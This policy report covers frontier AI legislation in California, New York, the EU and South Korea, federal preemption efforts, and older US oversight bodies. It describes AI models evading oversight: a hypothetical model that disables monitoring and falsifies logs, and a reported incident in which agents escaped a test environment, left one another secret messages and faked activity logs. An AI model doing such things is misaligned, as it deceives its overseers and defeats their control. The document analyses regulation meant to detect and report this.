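Both statutes concern the government's own systems, and the memos expressly exclude rules for anyone else's use of AI. An inventory can show that an agency has given its staff a chatbot, but not how the developer trained the underlying model or whether that model can help plan a cyberattack. Neither statute requires anyone to report a frontier model that no agency uses.

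## State laws in California and New York and the attempts to override them

California requires developers to report on frontier models even if no government agency uses the models. Since 1 January 2026, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required them to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. A president cannot revoke a state law, but Trump has ordered officials to challenge such laws in court, and members of Congress have proposed overriding them. So far, SB 53's narrow wording has limited it more than any federal action has.

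### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and large developers have more duties.

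| Duty | Who | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a new model | All, with risk assessments from large developers only | The public | No later than the model's release |
| Summary of risk assessments from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
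| Critical safety incident | All | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | 15 days after discovery |
| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | All | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |

In its framework, a company explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside assessors. The company can choose its own thresholds and safeguards, but must then follow them. SB 53 thus makes previously voluntary promises legally binding.

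These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

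There are four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with model weights, injury or death after a loss of control, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

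Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no fine under this clause if they don't. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for these risks who report a danger or a violation, and lets them sue over retaliation.

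By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. This partly answers the objection that a fixed computing threshold goes out of date, which critics also raised against Wiener's earlier bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But the department can only advise, and the legislature would have to pass another law to change the threshold.

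### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amendments brought the Act closer to California's SB 53, and both laws require large developers to publish safety protocols.

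New York's Act differs from California's law in two important ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White. New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department can fill gaps in the Act without waiting for the legislature, but a future governor who disliked the Act could use the same power to interpret it narrowly.

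Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026).

### A worked example

Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion in 2025 trains a model in May and June 2026. It uses 2 × 10^26 operations for the initial training and 1 × 10^26 for fine-tuning, for a total of 3 × 10^26, three times the threshold. In July its engineers start using the model to write code. On 10 August they discover that it has switched off a monitoring system and falsified the logs to hide this, and they conclude that the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk.

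The company must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services by 25 August. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. If the company found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. The company should also send the office a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally within three months. If it releases the model on 1 October, it must publish its transparency report by that date. It has no obligations to New York yet because the RAISE Act has not taken effect.

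Officials would have heard about this model much earlier under the federal rule that BIS proposed in 2024. If the company was already planning the run in January, it would have had to notify the bureau by 15 January 2026, more than three months before training began.

California does not require companies to give advance notice of training runs, list their large clusters or report who holds the model weights. The bureau would have collected all three. The state also requires only summaries of risk assessments. The federal proposal, however, had no separate deadline for reporting an incident, and companies' answers would have stayed confidential.

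### The first year in California

SB 53 is still in force and its mandate has not changed, but it is hard to tell how much it has produced. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page of the state's Office of Emergency Services describes the summaries that large developers must submit, but those summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office does not have to produce its first anonymised report on incidents until 2027. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

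The hearing was about the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public knows about it because the two companies disclosed it and OpenAI let in outside investigators.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why this reading of the law is plausible. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the clause on deception could apply. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception, which points towards a duty to report. But when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the models had tried to hide their actions, and it was even harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

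Evidence on the first of these points came in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the AI agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. That looks much more like deception, but it became public after Snow had spoken, and it is unclear whether his office has reconsidered. The case also exposes a flaw in the clause, because officials may need a detailed report to decide whether a company had to report at all.

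Publishing frameworks has made it easier for outsiders to check companies against their own promises. In a framework published in May 2026, OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained in September that OpenAI had released several models, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. Nolan and Forlini (2026) confirm in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the models' safety documents contain none. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and pointed to assessments under a separate framework. The Midas Project replied that the separate framework does not assess loss of control. Fortune (2026) reported that the group had also accused OpenAI in February of releasing a model without safeguards its framework required.

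The September complaint seems well founded on the facts, though a court might accept that the other assessments covered most of the same ground. The complaint also fits the prediction in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions because the law has no systematic way of checking compliance.

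Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in mid-November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). His claims include public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). It is unclear whether the suit also relies on SB 53, and California does not appear to have fined anyone under that law yet.

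OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the incident, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It is unclear whether the legislature has acted on the request.

A change of government in Sacramento could also weaken enforcement of California's law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a future attorney general could leave it unenforced, much as BIS did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies would still have to publish their frameworks, and the public could see if they stopped.

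### Attempts to override the state laws

In May 2025, before California passed SB 53, the House approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general, including Bonta, wrote to Congress in opposition, arguing that states must be free to respond to AI's risks, especially those to children (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). Congress passed the bill without the preemption provision.

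Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Trump told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge such laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. Bonta objected to the FCC's inquiry as well (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

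Trump's order did not deter Hochul from signing the RAISE Act eight days later. There is no clear sign that the task force has sued over her law or SB 53. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from October 2026, treats Colorado as the test case. Colorado's 2024 AI law dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so a ruling on it might decide little about safety reports.

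The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026 would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft, unlike the moratorium, would replace those laws with federal duties, including audits of the largest developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

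By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law generally preempting state AI laws, and no court appears to have struck down SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

The US Constitution makes itself, federal laws made under it, and treaties superior to state law, but not executive orders. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by order, because a president's power to issue an order must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. No act of Congress gives the president power to cancel state rules on AI safety.

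A federal agency can sometimes override state law by regulation, but only within powers that Congress has given it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). This claim is too strong as a general rule about agencies. It is much more persuasive about the FCC, because Congress gave the commission power over communications networks, and a developer's safety assessment has little to do with those networks.

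The task force can ask a court to strike down a state law, but it needs a legal ground other than the president's order. It could argue that California is regulating commerce in other states. The Supreme Court made this harder in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. A free speech argument may be more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they moderated certain kinds of content. A developer could argue that having to publish its views on catastrophic risk is similar, though the state could more easily defend a requirement to report actual incidents to officials.

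A future administration could also use federal contracts to narrow SB 53 one company at a time, without a vote in Congress. The California law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract with a frontier developer. If the Pentagon bought a model under a contract that forbade any disclosure of its test results, the developer could argue that it no longer had to publish them.

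Another clause makes SB 53 more durable. The Office of Emergency Services may let companies meet their incident reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict. If a later president revoked or weakened that document, the office would have to withdraw its approval, and companies would again have to report under state rules. KPMG says it is unclear whether this option reduces the risk of a federal challenge.

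### One national rule or several state ones

Companies that favour a single federal law argue that they should not have to follow different rules in each state. Pozza and colleagues cite New York's 72-hour deadline as an example of this fragmentation. So far, the differences between the frontier laws impose only a modest burden. Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and a company that reports everywhere within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard, which would make the three laws a national standard in practice. The burden would grow if more states passed laws with different definitions, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that state bills are converging on published safety frameworks.

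A better argument for a national rule is that the federal government can do more with the information. Arnold and Llerena point out that states often lack the expertise and authority to deal with national security threats. California's emergency office is allowed to pass incident reports to federal agencies, but SB 53 gives it no similar permission for the summaries of internal risks, which may contain the earliest warnings. Congress could also require what California left out, such as outside audits and notice of large training runs.

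The main argument for keeping the state laws is that nothing would replace them. The federal reporting duty ended in January 2025, and the 2026 arrangements are voluntary. If Congress had passed the moratorium, no American law would now require a frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), adds that SB 53 can give federal lawmakers practical evidence about what works. It also recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

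These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the advantages of a national rule are reasons to replace the state laws with a stronger federal one, not to remove them first. The Obernolte-Trahan draft comes much closer to a fair exchange than the moratorium did, because its reports and audits would be mandatory. But a later administration might decline to enforce them, and developers might have no duties under state law for three years. Congress could avoid most of this risk by overriding state duties only while an equivalent federal duty is in force and officials are applying it, or by setting a federal minimum that states may exceed.

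The midterm elections have made simple preemption less likely. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. It predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue but says a federal standard is possible. A federal law setting that standard would probably still need Trump's signature.

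## Statutes in the European Union and South Korea

While Congress has left frontier models to state laws such as California's, the European Union and South Korea have each passed a single statute for their whole territory. Political leaders changed soon after each law passed, and neither has been repealed. But EU legislators have postponed a large part of the AI Act, and the South Korean government has promised to hold off on penalizing companies under its AI Basic Act for at least a year.

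Leadership changed less in the EU than in South Korea. European elections ended on 9 June 2024, four days before the AI Act was signed, and a new European Commission, the EU's executive, took office that December under the same president, Ursula von der Leyen. South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. Lee Jae-myung, from the rival Democratic Party, won the presidency in June 2025.

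### What the AI Act requires of the largest models

The AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, began on 2 August 2025. Developers whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's law and in the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

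The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. This closes a gap in the American proposal, under which BIS might have learned of a late-planned run only after it had ended. A company that decides on 20 July to train such a model for sale in Europe should notify the Commission by 3 August. The developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

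*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", a vaguer deadline than California's 15 days. The information stays confidential, although the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

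It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company never releases. The Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, a model counts as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it sells. A model that only helps its developer design the next model might therefore fall outside the Act.

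### An office inside the Commission

The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, before the AI Act that the office enforces became law, much as the US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute. The Act defines the office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. A future Commission could therefore rename the office or reorganise its staff without new legislation, but the Commission would still have the duty to supervise models. The arrangement gives the office no independence from the commissioners who run it.

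For the first year, the Commission could not punish a developer that ignored the model duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for its own tests, order a developer to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

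The European Commission says it will turn to "technical compliance dialogues" with developers before fines, and promises to continue or intensify those dialogues. It is unclear how much the office has used its formal powers since August.

### How legislators amended the Act in eight months

The Commission can propose amendments to the Act, but the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must both approve them. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would mainly amend the rules for "high-risk" AI. These rules cover AI used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

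Parliament adopted its first position on 26 March 2026, and negotiators reached a provisional deal with the Council on 7 May. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

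White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that legislators separated the AI amendments from a wider package on data protection and cybersecurity to meet that deadline. The rest of the package was still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect.

| | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
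| Commission's power to enforce them | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk AI used for sensitive purposes | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" systems and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

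Legislators used the same package to tighten the law by banning AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to systems built for that purpose and to systems without reasonable safeguards that can foreseeably be made to do it. In January 2026, the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X after sexualised images made with its Grok tool spread there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

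Adding the ban could have delayed the Omnibus. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Belgium supported a Spanish proposal for a new prohibited practice but warned that it should not hold up the legislation. The ban began less than 11 months after the Grok investigation opened, so reopening a statute can also strengthen it.

### The model duties were left almost untouched

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, changes one paragraph in the chapter on general-purpose models. That paragraph concerns codes of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish its assessment, but it can no longer approve one through a formal implementing act. The regulation leaves the threshold, the notification deadline, the duties to evaluate models and report incidents,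 and the fines as they were in 2024. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), another law firm's summary, also describes the main obligations for these models as generally unchanged.

The main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules applied much less to the rules for models. Technical standards for high-risk systems were late, but the Act lets developers of the largest models rely on a code of practice until there is a standard, and most of them had signed one. Many member states had been slow to set up authorities to enforce the high-risk rules, whereas the Commission supervises models itself. The model rules also affect few companies, all of them rich, so the burden on small businesses was a weaker argument for delay.

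The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's role by giving it sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and for AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. In these cases it can inspect company premises and impose daily penalties, and it must publish its decisions on violations. The US centre has no comparable duty to publish.

An office can become weaker if its workload grows but its budget doesn't. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising models by 2030. The Omnibus added a requirement for "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure. Legislators can still appropriate too little, as Congress can for a programme it has authorized.

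The Commission can also loosen the model duties without Parliament amending the Act. It can change the computing threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would no longer be covered automatically. Such an update could be justified, and the Commission could still designate the model individually. But a Commission that wanted to supervise fewer models could decline to designate it.

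### The argument over delay

EU legislators gave two main reasons for the postponement. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance did not yet exist, and national authorities and testing bodies were not ready. These delays made the burden heavier than expected. Starting on time would have made companies pay for compliance work that they might have to redo once the standards appeared. The Council also presented the package as a step towards "a more competitive European Union", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

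Civil society groups such as European Digital Rights opposed the wider digital package as a rollback of fundamental rights. The high-risk rules give their concern a clear basis. Legislators deny in the Omnibus any intention to reduce protection, but a person whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job in early 2027 will lack safeguards the original Act would have provided. Public institutions also caused part of the delay they cited. A day after enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) was still calling on member states to designate national authorities properly and give them enough resources.

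Some effects of the delay will outlast it, because the Act exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. For example, a tool for ranking job applicants that goes on sale in October 2027 would have had to comply from its first sale under the original timetable. Under the new one, the company can keep selling the same design to private employers after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. If the tool is intended for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030. Companies that often redesign their software will lose the exemption sooner, but the delay gives other companies a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes.

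The case for some delay was still reasonable, especially for small manufacturers that cannot afford to guess wrong about what a future standard will require. Legislators also improved on the European Commission's proposal, under which the rules would have started once the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, or by a final deadline. That would have let the executive influence when the law began. Parliament and the Council instead wrote fixed dates into the law, so a further delay will need another vote. If the standards are late again, though, companies will be able to make the same argument for delay in 2027.

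### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's ruling and opposition parties reached an agreement on the country's AI law before the Assembly approved it, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The Act combines support for the AI industry with safety and transparency duties, such as labelling AI-generated content. It took effect on 22 January 2026, a year and a day after its enactment.

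The government had opened an AI safety institute inside a state-funded electronics research institute in November 2024, a month before the Assembly voted. The Act then gave this work a legal basis. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists a safety research institute among the bodies the Act provides for, along with a national AI committee chaired by the president. The protection is limited because the Act permits the science minister to operate the institute but does not require it. A minister might be able to close it without asking the Assembly.

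Article 32 of the Act sets safety duties for the most computationally demanding AI systems. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The threshold, 10^26 operations according to AlgeriaTech, is set in a decree that the government can amend without a vote in the Assembly. The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* reports that only a few of the most advanced systems are expected to face these duties.

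The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,400), about one eight-hundredth of the €15 million that the Commission can impose on even a small model developer. The grounds for fines include failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, refusing an inspection and disobeying an order to correct a violation. A developer that neglected its safety duties would therefore probably be fined only if it also disobeyed such an order.

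### The Act under a new president

Lee took office more than seven months before the Act's duties began. He had time to seek a postponement, and his party held a majority in the Assembly. His government kept the date but made the law easier on companies through the detailed rules and its enforcement policy.

The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the draft decree of September 2025 already mentioned a possible grace period to limit confusion and the burden on companies. DigiconAsia reports that some industry observers warned that smaller firms might suspend their services or move to Japan, where the rules are voluntary. Critics also feared that AI labels would put customers off legitimate products. The science minister, Bae Kyunghoon, defended the decree as a "cornerstone" of South Korea's ambition to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and his ministry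 promised a year without fines.

Accounts differ on what the grace period covers. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reports that for at least one year it covers both fact-finding investigations and fines. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* adds that the ministry expects to investigate or impose fines only in exceptional circumstances. AlgeriaTech argues that only the fines are on hold and that officials can still inspect companies and issue orders. These accounts are partly compatible, since the ministry keeps its legal powers even if it plans to use them rarely, though its plans matter more to companies than the powers themselves.

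The Assembly has since amended the Act. According to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), the amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 require public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and they also support people who have difficulty using AI. Industry was still complaining that the criteria for "high-impact" AI, the Act's category for sensitive uses, were unclear.

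Members introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, and *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes them. A bill from the conservative opposition would let the government designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security, and one from Lee's party would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. Another bill from Lee's party would drop the labelling duty for minor edits such as colour correction. None of the bills described would repeal the Act, and both main parties have proposed stricter safety rules as well as relief for companies.

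심 (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that in October 2026 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, praised South Korea's focus on guidance over punishment as a model for other countries. AWS has an obvious interest in light enforcement. A better measure of the Act's first year would be how many developers submitted safety results and what officials learned from them. It is unclear whether the ministry has received any such results, or how the safety institute's budget has changed under Lee.

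### Delay, grace periods and thin enforcement

A government that finds a statute inconvenient has options short of repeal. The European and South Korean cases involve three, which differ in who can use them and how visible they are.

| | Delay | Grace period | Thin enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The legislature | The legislature in advance, or a ministry later | Whoever sets budgets and priorities |
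| Does the duty bind companies meanwhile? | No | Yes, but with little or no risk of punishment | Yes, but violations may go unnoticed |
| When it ends | On a date in the law | On a date in the law, or when the ministry chooses | No set date |
| What the public sees | Proposals, votes and a new text | The law or an announcement | Often nothing |
| Example | EU high-risk duties | EU model duties, 2025–2026; South Korea, 2026 | A risk for the EU's AI Office |

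Delay has the largest immediate effect, because companies have no duty until the new date, but it is also the hardest to arrange. The EU needed eight months and the agreement of three institutions for its delay, while Trump revoked the American reporting duty in a day. Opponents of the EU delay had time to object, and legislators could demand something in return for their agreement.

A grace period can do much less damage if the law sets its end date. The EU's duties for AI model developers applied for a year before the Commission could penalize anyone, but developers still supplied information and discussed their safety practices with the AI Office. They knew that fines would become possible on 2 August 2026 and that the Commission could not extend the grace period on its own. American exporters, by contrast, expected no penalties under the AI Diffusion Rule once BIS had promised to rescind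 it.

South Korea's grace period falls between these two cases. The ministry has said that it supports the Act and has not promised to repeal any of it, but the period lasts "at least" one year, and the ministry could extend it without asking the Assembly. Even after the period ends, the fines may be too small to persuade a large foreign developer to comply. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) describes the ministry's approach as "minimal enforcement" that puts industrial growth ahead of punishment.

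Thin enforcement is the easiest to continue for years because nobody has to announce or defend it. It can also be hard to distinguish from sensible cooperation. The Commission's confidential dialogues with developers may fix problems faster than a fine would, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials are settling for too little. Regularly published figures on notifications, incident reports and evaluations would help them judge, and could leave out companies' secrets. South Korea's ministry will soon have to make its intentions clearer, since the minimum grace period ends on 22 January 2027.

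## Older US bodies and what studies of survival found

The AI bodies and laws are only a few years old, and most have seen only one change of government. Some older American oversight bodies have longer records, and political scientists have measured how long agencies, executive orders and federal programmes last.

### An office with a law but no money

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to advise its members on technical subjects such as nuclear waste and missile defence. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties, governed it. It produced about 750 studies in 23 years.

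In 1994 Republicans promised to cut the cost of Congress itself and won both houses for the first time in 40 years. Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year, said its studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. Defenders answered that no other source of technical advice had the trust of both parties. Congress gave the office no operating money for fiscal year 1996, and it closed on 29 September 1995.

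Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office simply by funding it. House appropriators proposed $6 million to do so in 2019, but the money was not in the final spending law. By then the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was doing its own technology assessments. More than 30 years after the closure, the office's supporters still have not secured funding, which is harder to win than the legal authorisation they already have.

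### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. Congress created it within the White House in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission recommended such a body. The 2004 law said that members served at the president's pleasure. A 2007 law dropped that wording and made the board an independent agency. It has five seats, and members serve six-year terms after Senate confirmation.

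According to LeBlanc and Felten's *Complaint* (2025), the Trump administration purported to remove both of them from the board on 27 January 2025. A third Democrat, the chair, was already due to leave. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a board that needs three members for a quorum. The Record reports that the board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue work already approved.

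The board had lost its quorum before. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) describes its staff of about eight preparing to work without a quorum because seats had gone unfilled. The board did not regain one until October 2018. A president may be able to stop such a board without dismissing anyone, because members' terms expire and the Senate cannot confirm people the president has not nominated.

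In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board prepared for another loss of its quorum with a new policy. Williams later explained that the policy allowed staff to keep writing reports, and the board to publish them, as long as one member remained. Staff used it on 2 April 2026 to issue PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, which also results in the collection of messages from Americans.

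The report largely praised the programme, but warned that the FBI might miss threats by searching the data for information about Americans too rarely. Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that this emphasis was unusual for a watchdog that had mostly worried about misuse. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it "a BethCLOB report". *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, described the report as comprehensive and its case for renewing the law as strong.

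The staff had access to classified records, so their factual findings may well be sound. But in 2023 the full board split three to two on the same programme. The majority wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' information, and Williams dissented. By 2026 no member of that majority was left on the board to object, so readers cannot tell how much of the change in emphasis reflects better conduct by the FBI and how much reflects the board's changed membership.

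### A cyber board with no members

Biden ordered the Cyber Safety Review Board to be created in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022. Its members were government officials and private experts, who investigated major cyber incidents and published their findings. In 2024 they concluded that an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, which had exposed government messages, should never have happened.

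On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary of the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees by memo. Its cyber review board was then investigating Chinese hacking of American telecommunications companies, according to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive puts the number of companies hacked at nine.

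The memo cited misuse of resources and invited members to reapply. TechTarget reports that an unnamed senior official gave another reason, that the department would no longer tolerate committees pushing agendas that undermined national security. In March 2025 the department announced that it would close several of its discretionary committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

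Trump did not include Biden's 2021 order among the 78 documents he revoked that day, but the board still could not investigate anything because it had no members.

| | Technology office | Privacy board | Cyber board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Statute never repealed | Statute in force | Order not revoked in January 2025 |
| Mandate | Unchanged on paper | Unchanged on paper | Unchanged on paper |
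| Means | No money since 1995 | One member of five; staff remain | All members dismissed |
| Output | None since 1995 | Staff reports only | Telecommunications inquiry interrupted |

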